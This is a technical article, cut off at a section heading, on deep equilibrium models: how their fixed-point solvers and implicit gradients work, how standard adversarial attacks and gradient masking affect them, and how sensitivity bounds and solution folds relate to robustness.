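# Adversarial robustness and solver stability of deep equilibrium models

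## What a deep equilibrium model computes and how it can be attacked

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network that obtains its internal state by solving an equation. An ordinary deep network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own numerical weights, and forms a prediction from the output of the last one. A DEQ has a single layer, f. Its internal state for an input x is a vector z* that this layer leaves unchanged:

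z* = f(z*, x)

Such a vector is an equilibrium, or fixed point, of the layer. A further step, often a linear map, turns it into class scores or word probabilities. Researchers have built DEQs for language modelling, image classification and several other tasks. *TorchDEQ* (Geng and Kolter, 2023) reimplements six published DEQs in a single software library.

A deep equilibrium model has two weaknesses that a stack of layers does not. Its definition does not limit how far the equilibrium z* moves when the input x changes slightly. In practice, the model also uses only an approximation of z* from an iterative solver, which may have stopped early or failed.

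### From a stack of layers to an equation

The starting point for Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, was the weight-tied network, in which every layer has the same weights and receives the input x afresh:

zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, x), starting from z₀ = 0

Weight tying limits generality less than one might expect, since any deep network has a weight-tied equivalent of the same depth whose width grows only linearly. Bai and colleagues observed that in such networks each further layer tended to change the state less than the one before, so that the state approached a fixed point. When only the limit matters, any root-finding method can be used to solve the fixed-point equation directly, without applying the layers one by one. Bai and colleagues also proved that stacking a second DEQ on the first adds no representational power.

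DEQs were designed to reduce the memory needed for training. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. Backpropagation computes that gradient by working backwards through the layers, using the intermediate values of every layer, so memory grows with depth. The gradient of a DEQ depends only on the equilibrium, so training doesn't need to store the intermediate values. On WikiText-103, a language-modelling benchmark, Bai and colleagues measured 24.7 GB of memory for a 70-layer weight-tied network and 3.3 GB for its DEQ counterpart, which also made slightly better predictions. The largest saving they report is 88%. However, the same DEQ was 2.4 times slower in training and 1.64 times slower in use.

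### A one-variable example

Most of what can go right or wrong in a DEQ already appears when the state is a single number. Take

z = tanh(wz + x)

where tanh is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1. The version with a vector z and a matrix of weights is a common teaching example; Gavves, in *Differential equations in neural networks*, uses it to introduce fixed-point solvers.

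Set w = 0.9. The right-hand side then has slope at most 0.9 in z, which makes it a contraction: it brings any two states closer together by at least that factor, and so exactly one equilibrium exists for every x. Let x = 0.01. Applying the inverse of tanh to both sides gives artanh(z) = 0.9z + 0.01. For small z, artanh(z) is close to z + z³/3, which leaves

0.1z + z³/3 = 0.01

Without the cubic term, the solution would be z = 0.1. At that value the left side is too large by 0.00033 and its slope is 0.1 + z² = 0.11, so z must decrease by about 0.003. A more precise calculation gives z* = 0.0969. The state is almost ten times as large as the input because the factor 0.9 feeds most of z back into itself.

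### Solving for the equilibrium

Every commonly used solver works with the residual r = f(z, x) − z, which is zero at an equilibrium, but solvers differ in how they turn the residual into a step. Two matrices help to compare them. The state Jacobian J is the derivative of f with respect to z, and the residual Jacobian K = I − J is the derivative of z − f(z, x) with respect to z, where I is the identity matrix. Both are evaluated at the equilibrium unless stated otherwise.

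Plain iteration adds the whole residual to the state, which replaces z with f(z, x). Close to an equilibrium, each step multiplies the error by J, so the method converges from a nearby start if every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1. In the example, J is 0.9(1 − z*²) = 0.892. Starting from zero, the first states are 0.0100, 0.0190 and 0.0271. After ten evaluations of f, the state is 0.0648, which is a third short of the solution. It takes about sixty evaluations to come within 0.0001 of the solution.

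Damped iteration adds only a fraction τ of the residual:

zₖ₊₁ = τ f(zₖ, x) + (1 − τ) zₖ

Damping leaves the equilibria unchanged, but each step now multiplies the error by τJ + (1 − τ)I. This helps when plain iteration overshoots. With w = −1.5 and x = 0, the only equilibrium is z = 0, where the slope is −1.5. Plain iteration jumps from one side of it to the other with growing amplitude until it settles into a permanent oscillation. With τ = 0.5, the factor becomes −0.25 and the method converges quickly. With w = 0.9, the same damping slows convergence because it raises the factor from 0.89 to 0.95.

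Newton's method replaces the layer near the current state by its linear approximation and solves that exactly:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + K⁻¹ rₖ, with K taken at zₖ

From zero, it reaches 0.0999 after one step and 0.0970 after two. For a real network, the step takes too much computation. *On Training Implicit Models* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that the Jacobian can exceed a million rows and a million columns. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size.

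Bai and colleagues (2019) used Broyden's method, which keeps a running estimate C of K⁻¹. The estimate starts as the identity, so the first step is a plain fixed-point step. After each step, the method compares the change in the state, Δz, with the change in the residual, Δr, and makes a rank-one correction to C so that C Δr = −Δz, as the true inverse would satisfy if f were linear. The solver stores these corrections in low-rank form and never forms the full matrix.

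Anderson acceleration works from the last few states instead. It first solves a small least-squares problem to find weights αᵢ, summing to 1, that make the weighted sum of the stored residuals as small as possible. It then takes the same weighted combination of the layer's outputs, Σ αᵢ f(zᵢ, x), as the next state. The weights can be negative, which lets the method extrapolate beyond the stored states. In the example, the states 0 and 0.0100 have residuals 0.0100 and 0.0090. The weights that cancel them are about −8.98 and 9.98, and the next state is 0.0998, compared with 0.0190 for plain iteration. With a scalar state and two stored points, Broyden's and Anderson's methods both reduce to the secant method, and both come within 0.0001 of z* after four evaluations of f.

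Besides speed, solvers differ in whether they find an equilibrium and how much memory they use. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) point out that an equilibrium can exist even where plain iteration diverges, and that a better solver may still find it. They also note that Broyden's method must store its corrections and Anderson's method its earlier states, during both training and inference. Plain iteration doesn't need this extra memory, which is easy to overlook when equilibrium models are described as using constant memory.

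The solver usually stops when the norm of the residual falls below a tolerance or when it reaches an iteration cap, the largest number of evaluations it may use. Many implementations first divide the residual by the size of f(z, x). Settings vary widely. A sample command in Geng and Kolter sets a cap of 20 and a tolerance of 0.01. The 2019 language models used a tolerance a thousand times looser in deployment than in training, with little loss of accuracy. For image classifiers, *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) uses a cap of only 8 in some configurations. A solver that hits the cap may return a state far from an equilibrium, which the rest of the network still processes.

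### The gradient through an equilibrium

Both training and attack need derivatives of a loss ℓ, the first with respect to the weights and the second with respect to the input. Backpropagating through every solver step would bring back the memory cost that the DEQ was meant to avoid. Implicit differentiation gets the derivative from the equation itself. The equilibrium depends on x, and for every x it satisfies z*(x) = f(z*(x), x). Differentiate both sides, using the chain rule on the right:

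dz*/dx = J dz*/dx + ∂f/∂x

Collect the terms in dz*/dx:

(I − J) dz*/dx = ∂f/∂x, and therefore dz*/dx = K⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

The implicit function theorem justifies the step provided that K has an inverse. The gradient of the loss is then

dℓ/dx = (∂ℓ/∂z*) K⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

and the same formula with θ in place of x gives the gradient for the weights θ. This is the exact gradient. No trace of the solver remains in it, so any solver will do for the forward pass.

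Software does not invert K here either. It looks for the vector u that solves

u = Jᵀu + (∂ℓ/∂z*)ᵀ

and then multiplies uᵀ by ∂f/∂x. The equation for u is itself a fixed-point equation, and a linear one, so the same solvers apply. They need only products of a vector with J, which automatic differentiation supplies without forming the matrix. The backward pass of a DEQ is thus a second solve, with a tolerance and an iteration cap of its own. In the running example K is 0.108 and ∂f/∂x is 0.991, so dz*/dx = 9.13.

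The second solve is slow, and when K is close to having no inverse it is also numerically delicate. For both reasons Geng and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute, which they named the phantom gradient and which also goes by the name of unrolled gradient. Take the state that the forward solver returned and treat it as a constant. Apply k further damped steps, with damping factor λ, and backpropagate through those k steps only. If the starting state is a true equilibrium, the result amounts to replacing K⁻¹ by

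λ(I + B + B² + … + Bᵏ⁻¹), with B = λJ + (1 − λ)I

which is the beginning of an infinite series for K⁻¹. When J is a contraction the sum converges to K⁻¹ as k grows. With five undamped steps the running example gives 3.99, less than half of the exact 9.13.

The shortfall seems to do little harm in training. Geng and colleagues proved that the unrolled gradient still points in a direction that increases the loss if the approximation is close enough. In their experiments, it made training 1.4 to 1.7 times faster, with accuracy comparable to or better than that from the exact gradient. The effect on an attack is less clear. The truncated sum loses the most in directions where J has an eigenvalue near 1, and the state can respond strongly to the input in those directions.

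### Adversarial examples and the standard attacks

An adversarial example is an input that differs from a correctly classified one by at most a small amount ε but that the model assigns to a different class. For images, the difference is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single pixel value) or the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). A common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

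Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common attack. It repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step that increases the loss, and projects the result back into the permitted region around the original input. Under an ℓ∞ limit it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount. Against a DEQ, each step requires one forward solve and either one backward solve or its unrolled substitute. DEQs are not inherently robust to PGD. Yang and colleagues trained one in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 92.5% of clean test images correctly, but ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

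PGD fails when a model's gradients are useless to it, which can happen even if the model isn't robust. This is called gradient masking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant doesn't change the model's decisions, but in finite-precision arithmetic it drives the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

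Their remedy is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. One of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the combination on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models, lists each model's accuracy under it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

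Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is particularly useful for testing DEQs because it doesn't use gradients. The attacker sees only the class scores. The ℓ∞ version starts from random vertical stripes at the full permitted strength. At each step it picks a random square patch, shifts each colour channel in the patch to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's margin over its nearest rival. The patches get smaller as the attack goes on. The procedure doesn't depend on whether the scores came from a true equilibrium or on how well the backward solve worked. If Square Attack succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are probably the problem.

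Adversarial training is the main empirical defence. For each training batch, it runs an attack, usually PGD, against the current model, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked inputs. This is slow on a DEQ because each training step includes several attack steps, and each attack step runs the solver forward and backward. With a cap of 8 forward and 7 backward iterations, ten steps of PGD can take 80 forward and 70 backward solver iterations before each weight update. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues, 2021) updates the state, the backward vector u and the attacked input together in a single iteration, and reports adversarial training about three times as fast.

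### The equilibrium, the returned state and the attacker's gradient

Papers on DEQs often write z* for three things that can differ: the exact solution of the equation, the state the solver returned, and the point at which someone evaluated the gradient formula. In the running example, the exact equilibrium is 0.0969, and its derivative with respect to x is 9.13. Plain iteration from zero, capped at ten evaluations, returns 0.0648, and the derivative of that state, taken through all ten steps, is 6.43. An attacker who puts the returned state into the formula for the exact gradient gets 9.55, which matches neither derivative.

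Now suppose a classifier assigns class A whenever the state exceeds 0.05. x must fall by 0.0050 to change the class at the exact equilibrium, but by only 0.0023 to change it in the ten-step program. A proof that the equilibrium stays in class A for every decrease up to 0.004 would therefore be correct, yet the program would still give the wrong answer at 0.003. A solver that stops early can also be more robust than the equilibrium, because the state it returns may respond less to x. The ten-step state does respond less here (6.43, against 9.13 for the equilibrium), and the program is more fragile only because it starts nearer the threshold.

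The attacker's error is harmless in this example because PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign is right. An image has thousands of input values, so an error in the gradient can flip some signs and not others. Yang and colleagues point out that the exact gradient is no longer exact if the solver has not reached an equilibrium, and that both the exact and the unrolled gradient bypass the forward solver's intermediate states. Geng and Kolter drop the labels "exact" and "inexact" in their library because numerical error enters both solves. That is reasonable for training, where a roughly right direction is enough, but less suitable for testing robustness, where a poor gradient makes the attack fail and the model is then scored as robust.

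## How far an equilibrium moves when the input changes

The derivative dz*/dx, which both training and attacks use, also measures how robust an equilibrium is. Where it is large, a small change in the input moves the equilibrium a long way. The derivative describes the exact equilibrium, not the state returned by a solver with a capped number of iterations.

### The sensitivity matrix

Let z₀ solve z − f(z, x) = 0 for the input x₀. Suppose f is continuously differentiable near (z₀, x₀) and the residual Jacobian K is invertible at that point. Then, by the implicit function theorem, every input x close enough to x₀ has exactly one equilibrium z*(x) near z₀. The function z* is differentiable, and z*(x₀) = z₀.

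The derivative of this function is the one already found by implicit differentiation:

dz*/dx = K⁻¹B, where B = ∂f/∂x

This product is the sensitivity matrix. A small input change δ moves the equilibrium by approximately K⁻¹Bδ.

B is the effect of the input on the layer's output when the state is held fixed, and K⁻¹ adds the feedback through the state. When every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1, K⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + J + J² + …, where I gives the direct effect and each further power of J adds the effect of one more pass through the layer.

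The same inverse affects training. When a DEQ's state is a single number, K is 1 minus the slope of the layer, and *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) points out that the weight gradient may become unbounded as K approaches zero. A DEQ whose state is very sensitive to its input can therefore also be unstable to train.

### The smallest singular value of K

How large K⁻¹ can be follows from the singular value decomposition K = UΣVᵀ. The columns uᵢ of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns vᵢ of V, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values σᵢ. K turns each vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ, so K⁻¹ turns each uᵢ into vᵢ/σᵢ. It stretches a vector most when that vector points along the uᵢ with the smallest singular value, which gives

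‖K⁻¹‖₂ = 1/σ_min(K)

The sensitivity matrix then has norm at most ‖B‖₂/σ_min(K). If σ_min(K) is zero, K has no inverse and the implicit function theorem no longer applies.

### A global bound for contractions

A bound that holds for input changes of any size needs no derivatives at all. Suppose f is a contraction in z with factor κ below 1, and has Lipschitz constant L_x in x. Let z₁ and z₂ be the equilibria for inputs x₁ and x₂. Insert the intermediate term f(z₂, x₁) and apply the triangle inequality:

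‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ ‖f(z₁, x₁) − f(z₂, x₁)‖ + ‖f(z₂, x₁) − f(z₂, x₂)‖ ≤ κ‖z₁ − z₂‖ + L_x‖x₁ − x₂‖

Move the term with κ to the left and divide by 1 − κ:

‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ L_x/(1 − κ) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

In the running example z = tanh(0.9z + x), κ is 0.9 and L_x is 1, so the bound on the equilibrium's slope is 10. The slope reaches this bound at x = 0, where z* = 0, K = 0.1 and B = 1. At x = 1 the equilibrium is 0.952 and its slope is only 0.10, because tanh is nearly flat there. The bound is about a hundred times larger than the slope at x = 1 because it must also hold at x = 0.

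Contraction guarantees a unique equilibrium, but robustness depends on how far the contraction factor κ is below 1. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) restructures the layer so that the largest ‖J‖₂ over all states is below 1, which makes plain iteration converge in both the forward and backward passes. If κ is 0.99, the layer meets this condition, but ‖K⁻¹‖₂ can still reach 100.

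Contraction is also stricter than necessary. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, proved a bound of the same form in which a one-sided Lipschitz constant replaces κ. This constant is the largest value over all states of the matrix measure

μ(J) = lim (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h falls to zero

When J is a single number, μ(J) equals J, including its sign, so negative feedback no longer worsens the bound. With w = −1.5, plain iteration oscillates forever at x = 0. The ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1.5, so the contraction bound doesn't apply. The one-sided constant is 0, which gives a bound of 1, and the equilibrium's steepest actual slope is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The fact that plain iteration fails to converge is therefore not evidence that the equilibrium is fragile.

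All these bounds depend on the norm. Jafarpour and colleagues work in the ℓ∞ norm because tiny changes spread over the whole input can still have a large effect on a network with a small ℓ2 constant. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. With an ℓ2 gain of 10, the state could move by up to about 17.

### Why eigenvalues are not enough

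The eigenvalues of J determine whether plain iteration converges near an equilibrium, but in general they do not determine the sensitivity. They do when J is normal (JJᵀ = JᵀJ), because the singular values of K are then the distances |1 − λᵢ| between the eigenvalues and 1. Even then, the spectral radius, the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue, does not determine the sensitivity. Eigenvalues of 0.9 and −0.9 have the same magnitude, but they give gains of 10 and 0.53.

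For other matrices the eigenvalues can be wrong by any factor. Silva (2026), in *Response Renormalization for Critical Deep Equilibrium Models*, gives a two-dimensional example:

J = [[1 − ε, M], [0, 1 − ε]]

K⁻¹ = [[1/ε, M/ε²], [0, 1/ε]]

where ε is the distance of both eigenvalues from 1 and M is the strength with which the second coordinate feeds into the first. With ε = 0.1 and M = 1, the spectral radius is 0.9, which suggests a gain of 10. The inverse is

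K⁻¹ = [[10, 100], [0, 10]]

and its norm is about 101. A unit push on the second coordinate builds up to 10 through that coordinate's own feedback. Those 10 units then push the first coordinate, whose feedback multiplies them by 10 again. The eigenvalues record how strongly each coordinate feeds back on itself, and M doesn't appear in them.

Plain iteration also behaves differently from what the spectral radius suggests. After k steps, an initial error in the second coordinate causes an error in the first that is k · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ times as large. This error peaks at 3.9 times the original after nine or ten steps. A solver capped at 8 steps would stop while the error was still growing.

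A different norm still gives a contraction bound. J has Euclidean norm 1.53, so it is not a contraction in that norm, but it contracts with factor 0.951 in a norm that counts the second coordinate ten times as heavily as the first. A unit push on the second coordinate has length 10 in this norm, so the movement is at most 10/(1 − 0.951), which is about 206 with the unrounded factor. The true movement is 100.5. The new norm makes the proof of convergence work, but the bound on the movement is still large, in part because converting between the norms contributes a factor of 10.

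### When a large K⁻¹ changes the prediction

A strongly amplified state need not change the prediction. Let the class scores be y = Cz*, where C is the readout matrix. (For a nonlinear readout, C is its derivative.) The chain rule gives

dy/dx = C K⁻¹ B = Σᵢ (C vᵢ)(uᵢᵀB)/σᵢ

Each term of the sum belongs to one singular direction of K. A small σᵢ makes its term large only if neither uᵢᵀB nor C vᵢ is close to zero. The first condition means that some input change pushes the state equation along uᵢ, and the second means that the readout responds to movement along vᵢ. Silva states that, similarly, a weak direction affects the update of a weight during training only if the loss changes along vᵢ and the weight can push along uᵢ.

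In the two-dimensional example, each entry of K⁻¹ gives the gain from one input coordinate to one readout coordinate. The gain is 100 from the second coordinate to the first, 10 from either coordinate to itself, and 0 from the first to the second. A bound that multiplies the norms ‖C‖, ‖K⁻¹‖ and ‖B‖ gives 101 in all four cases. The input-to-output constant of Jafarpour and colleagues is also a product of separate factors, so it can also greatly overestimate the gain.

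A classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between its scores, so a perturbation direction that raises all the scores equally doesn't change the prediction, however large its gain. Let c be the row of C for the correct class minus the row for a rival class, and let m be the correct class's lead over that rival. To first order, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can reduce the lead by at most r times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of cK⁻¹B, so the rival class can overtake once r exceeds m divided by that sum.

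Good alignment at one input is weak protection, though, because K, B and their singular vectors change with the input, and an attacker can search for an input where they line up badly. Random noise is also a poor test. Its typical component along any one direction is 1/√d of its length, where d is the number of input values (about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image), but an attacker can put the whole perturbation along the worst direction.

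### Where the local formula stops holding

The sensitivity matrix is a derivative, so its value at the clean input can badly underestimate the effect of an attack. In the running example with w = 0.9, the equilibrium at x = 0.1 is 0.502, and its slope with respect to x is 2.29. The table compares two changes from x = 0.1. The path bound multiplies the length of the input change by the steepest slope along the path.

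| Input change | First-order prediction | Actual movement | Path bound | Global bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As the input moves from 0.1 towards −0.1, it passes through zero, where the slope is 10. The formula evaluated at 0.1 doesn't account for this steep region, so the state moves more than twice as far as predicted.

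The formula also describes only one branch of solutions. With w = 1.5 and x = 0, there are three equilibria, at 0 and ±0.859. The outer two have a slope of only 0.43, so they look robust. But if a solver returns the positive equilibrium for one input and the negative one for a nearby input, the state moves by about 1.7. This can happen because the implicit function theorem guarantees only that a nearby equilibrium exists, and the solver may converge to a different one.

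ReLU layers need separate treatment because ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero and no derivative there. Between kinks the layer is linear, and the sensitivity formula is exact until some unit switches on or off. For example, the equilibrium of z = max(0, 0.9z + x) is 0 for negative x and 10x for positive x. At x = −0.001 the formula gives a sensitivity of 0, but raising x by 0.1 moves the equilibrium to 0.99.

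A kink can even remove the equilibrium while ‖K⁻¹‖ stays bounded. Replacing 0.9 by 2 gives z = max(0, 2z + x), which has two equilibria, 0 and −x, when x is negative. They meet at x = 0, and there are none for positive x. K is 1 at the first equilibrium and −1 at the second, so ‖K⁻¹‖ is 1 at every negative x. To rule this out, K must be invertible on each side of the kink, and every weighted average of its two values must also be non-zero. Here the equal-weight average is zero.

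The contraction bound avoids the problem because deriving it doesn't require differentiating f. Jafarpour and colleagues also extend their one-sided bound to activations, such as ReLU, that never decrease and never stretch distances.

### From a derivative to a finite change

Between the derivative at one input and a constant for all inputs lies a bound along the path of the perturbation. Let the input move in a straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ, with s running from 0 to 1. The equilibrium then moves at the rate

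dz*/ds = K⁻¹Bδ

with K and B taken at the current point. If ‖K⁻¹‖ ≤ R and ‖B‖ ≤ β along the whole path, integration gives a total movement of at most Rβ‖δ‖.

This argument assumes that the branch lasts until s = 1. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) gives conditions that ensure this. The equation must be twice continuously differentiable, and there must be a bounded region of states that contains the starting equilibrium and has no equilibrium on its boundary at any point of the path. The bound on K⁻¹ must hold at every equilibrium inside the region. If the branch stopped early, its bounded speed would make the state converge. By continuity, the limit would be an equilibrium inside the region, where K is invertible, so the branch could continue, a contradiction. For tanh layers, the region can be a box from −2 to 2 in each coordinate, because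 every coordinate of an equilibrium lies strictly between −1 and 1.

The difficult part is bounding K⁻¹ at states that nobody has computed. One tool is a perturbation result that Borisevich also states. If K has smallest singular value σ at the clean equilibrium and changes by at most e < σ, its inverse has norm at most 1/(σ − e). For a tanh layer with weight matrix W, J at an equilibrium is diag(1 − z*²)W, which depends on the input only through the state. Suppose K changes by at most H per unit of movement in the state. After the state has moved a distance r, its speed is at most β‖δ‖/(σ − Hr). Integrating this gives

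σr − Hr²/2 ≤ β‖δ‖

and the branch is certain to survive as long as β‖δ‖ is below σ²/(2H). The guaranteed perturbation size thus shrinks with the square of the smallest singular value, so halving σ leaves a quarter of the guarantee. In the running example at x = 0.1, σ is 0.326, H is at most 1.8 and β is at most 1, which guarantees changes of up to 0.03. The equilibrium in fact survives any change, because the layer is a contraction.

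To cover an attack, the bound has to hold for every permitted perturbation, not just those along one line. The usual attacks permit a convex region of inputs, so a straight line from the clean input to any point in the region stays inside it. Even then, the result applies only to the branch that starts at the clean equilibrium. As Borisevich notes, other equilibria may exist, and a solver that restarts from zero for the perturbed input may converge to one of them.

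### Layers that contract in z but are steep in x

The global bound needs one κ and one L_x for all inputs. A layer can contract for every single input and still have no such constants. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, illustrate this with

f(z, x) = z − η(xz − 1), for x between 0 and 1 and η between 0 and 1

whose only equilibrium is z* = 1/x. The slope in z is 1 − ηx, which is below 1 for every positive x. At x = 0.01 with η = 0.5, the contraction factor is 0.995 and K is 0.005. The input derivative is B = −ηz* = −50, and the sensitivity is −50/0.005 = −10,000. Two effects combine here. K shrinks as x falls, and B grows because the input multiplies the state.

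Liu and colleagues proved that the example is typical of a large class. They call a layer regular if it contracts in z for each input x, with a contraction factor that varies continuously with x, and if its Lipschitz constant in x grows at most linearly with the size of the state. On a bounded set of inputs, the equilibrium maps of regular layers are exactly the locally Lipschitz functions, which have a finite Lipschitz constant in some neighbourhood of each input. Contraction at each input separately does not bound the sensitivity, because no single constant has to hold for all inputs.

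Trained models show some of this steepness. Liu and colleagues compared model outputs on original and perturbed test inputs and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. In two image-deblurring models, the ratio started at 0.14 and 0.44 after one iteration and levelled off at about 5. In a model of steady fluid flow, it rose from 23 to about 367 over 50 iterations. Accuracy improved as the ratio grew, so the rise doesn't indicate a failing solver. Liu and colleagues did not choose the perturbations to maximize the ratio, so these figures are lower bounds on the worst case.

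Liu and colleagues conclude that the steepness belongs to the function the model has to learn. They advise against imposing a global Lipschitz bound, because it would exclude such functions, and recommend building in knowledge of the specific problem instead. This is persuasive for deblurring and fluid flow, where the correct answer can change quickly with the input. It is much less persuasive for image classification under small perturbations. A change of 8/255 per pixel rarely alters what a photograph shows, so the correct label is constant over almost every permitted region, and a steep change of class there is an error.

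Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, keep more control over the steepness. In their model the weights themselves depend on the input:

z = φ(W(x)z + b(x))

where φ is an activation such as ReLU. They keep a margin γ > 0 in the stability condition that is the same for every input, so the inverse cannot grow without limit as it does in the 1/x example. For two inputs x and x′ they prove

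‖z*(x) − z*(x′)‖ ≤ (q/γ)(ℓ_W‖z*(x′)‖ + ℓ_b)‖x − x′‖

where ℓ_W and ℓ_b are the Lipschitz constants of W and b, and q comes from the weighting of the norm. The size of the state appears because a change in W acts on the equation in proportion to the state it multiplies. The proof compares the two equilibria directly, without derivatives, so it covers ReLU. For ReLU the same kind of argument limits the state to q‖b(x)‖/γ. On images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range, the slope therefore has a finite bound, but one that can grow like 1/γ², where fixed weights would give 1/γ.

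The added flexibility improves accuracy for a given size. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, Gokhale and colleagues report 78.3% with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier DEQ with fixed weights and 172,000 parameters. The comparison doesn't include accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how much the steeper map reduces robustness.

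## Singular points and the attacks that use them

The derivative bounds above require K to be invertible, and they weaken as its smallest singular value falls. At a singular point, that value is zero. The usual singular point is a fold, where two equilibria merge and then disappear as the input changes. A solver that was returning one of them must then return something else, possibly far away.

### Where two equilibria merge

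With w = 2, the running example becomes z = tanh(2z + x). Solving for x makes the equilibria easy to find:

x = artanh(z) − 2z

At x = 0 there are three, at −0.958, 0 and 0.958. As x rises, the lowest and the middle one approach each other, and they meet where the curve turns back:

dx/dz = 1/(1 − z²) − 2 = 0

This gives z² = 1/2, so the lower branch ends at z = −0.707 and x = 0.533. By symmetry, the upper branch ends at z = 0.707 and x = −0.533. For x above 0.533, only the upper equilibrium remains, and just past the fold it lies at z = 0.987. If a solver has been tracking the lower branch, its state changes from about −0.71 to about 0.99 as x passes 0.533.

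This layer has folds only if w is above 1. They lie at x = ±(w z_f − artanh z_f), where z_f = √(1 − 1/w). This gives ±0.02 for w = 1.1 and ±1.30 for w = 3, so stronger feedback widens the range of inputs with three equilibria. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) derives the same formula, up to scaling, for a model of how a network divides its load between two expert sub-networks. In that model, the outer two equilibria are stable and the middle one is unstable. Likewise, plain iteration in this layer converges to the outer two and moves away from the middle one.

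In many dimensions, a singular K has a vector v with Kv = 0 and a vector u with uᵀK = 0. Let the input change by a small δ and the state by η along v. The linear effect of η drops out of the equation's component along u, which leaves

uᵀBδ ≈ ½ c η²

where c is the second derivative of z − f(z, x) along v, projected onto u. If uᵀBδ has the same sign as c, there are two solutions for η. If it has the opposite sign, there are none nearby. Borisevich calls the fold simple when K loses only one rank and both c and the effect of the input along u are non-zero.

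Singular inputs satisfy a single equation, det K = 0, so in a model with 3,072 input values they typically form surfaces of dimension 3,071. A straight path can cross such a surface without being precisely aimed, so an attacker doesn't need to hit an isolated point.

### Why a contraction has no folds

At a singular point Kv = 0, so Jv = v and ‖J‖ is at least 1 in every induced norm. Borisevich concludes that no contraction certificate in any induced norm can hold at a fold. The bound of Jafarpour and colleagues doesn't apply there either. It requires the one-sided constant, the matrix measure μ(J), to be below 1, but μ(J) is at least 1 because (I + hJ)v = (1 + h)v.

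A proof that the layer is a contraction rules out folds wherever the proof applies. *Critical Organization of p-Adic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states for its own networks that the number and stability of equilibria don't change where the derivative of the layer has norm at most some q below 1. But a layer can avoid singular points without being a contraction. The layer z = tanh(−2z + x) stretches some distances by a factor of up to 2, but its K always lies between 1 and 3, so it has no singular point. A singular point occurs only where J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which a large J need not have.

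### How steep the equilibrium becomes

For the one-variable layer, B = 1 − z² and K = 1 − w(1 − z²), so the sensitivity is

dz/dx = (1 − z²) / (1 − w(1 − z²))

With w = 2 the denominator is 2z² − 1, which vanishes at the fold. To see how fast the slope grows, let d = 0.533 − x be the distance to the fold and η the distance of the state from −0.707. The first derivative of x with respect to z is zero there, and the second is 2z/(1 − z²)² = −5.66. Therefore

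d ≈ 2.83 η², and η ≈ ±0.595 √d

The minus sign gives the lower branch and the plus sign the middle one. Differentiating the lower branch gives

dz/dx ≈ 0.297/√d

so the slope grows like 1 over the square root of the distance to the fold.

| Distance to fold | State | K | Exact slope | 0.297/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.857 | 0.467 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | −0.763 | 0.163 | 2.57 | 2.97 |
| 0.001 | −0.725 | 0.053 | 8.99 | 9.40 |
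| 0.0001 | −0.713 | 0.017 | 29.3 | 29.7 |

The slope grows without bound near the fold, but the state moves only 0.055 over the last 0.01 before it. The jump to the upper branch then moves the state by 1.69. Most of the possible damage here therefore comes from the change of branch, and a large K⁻¹ is mainly a sign that the fold is near.

### Hysteresis and the solver's starting point

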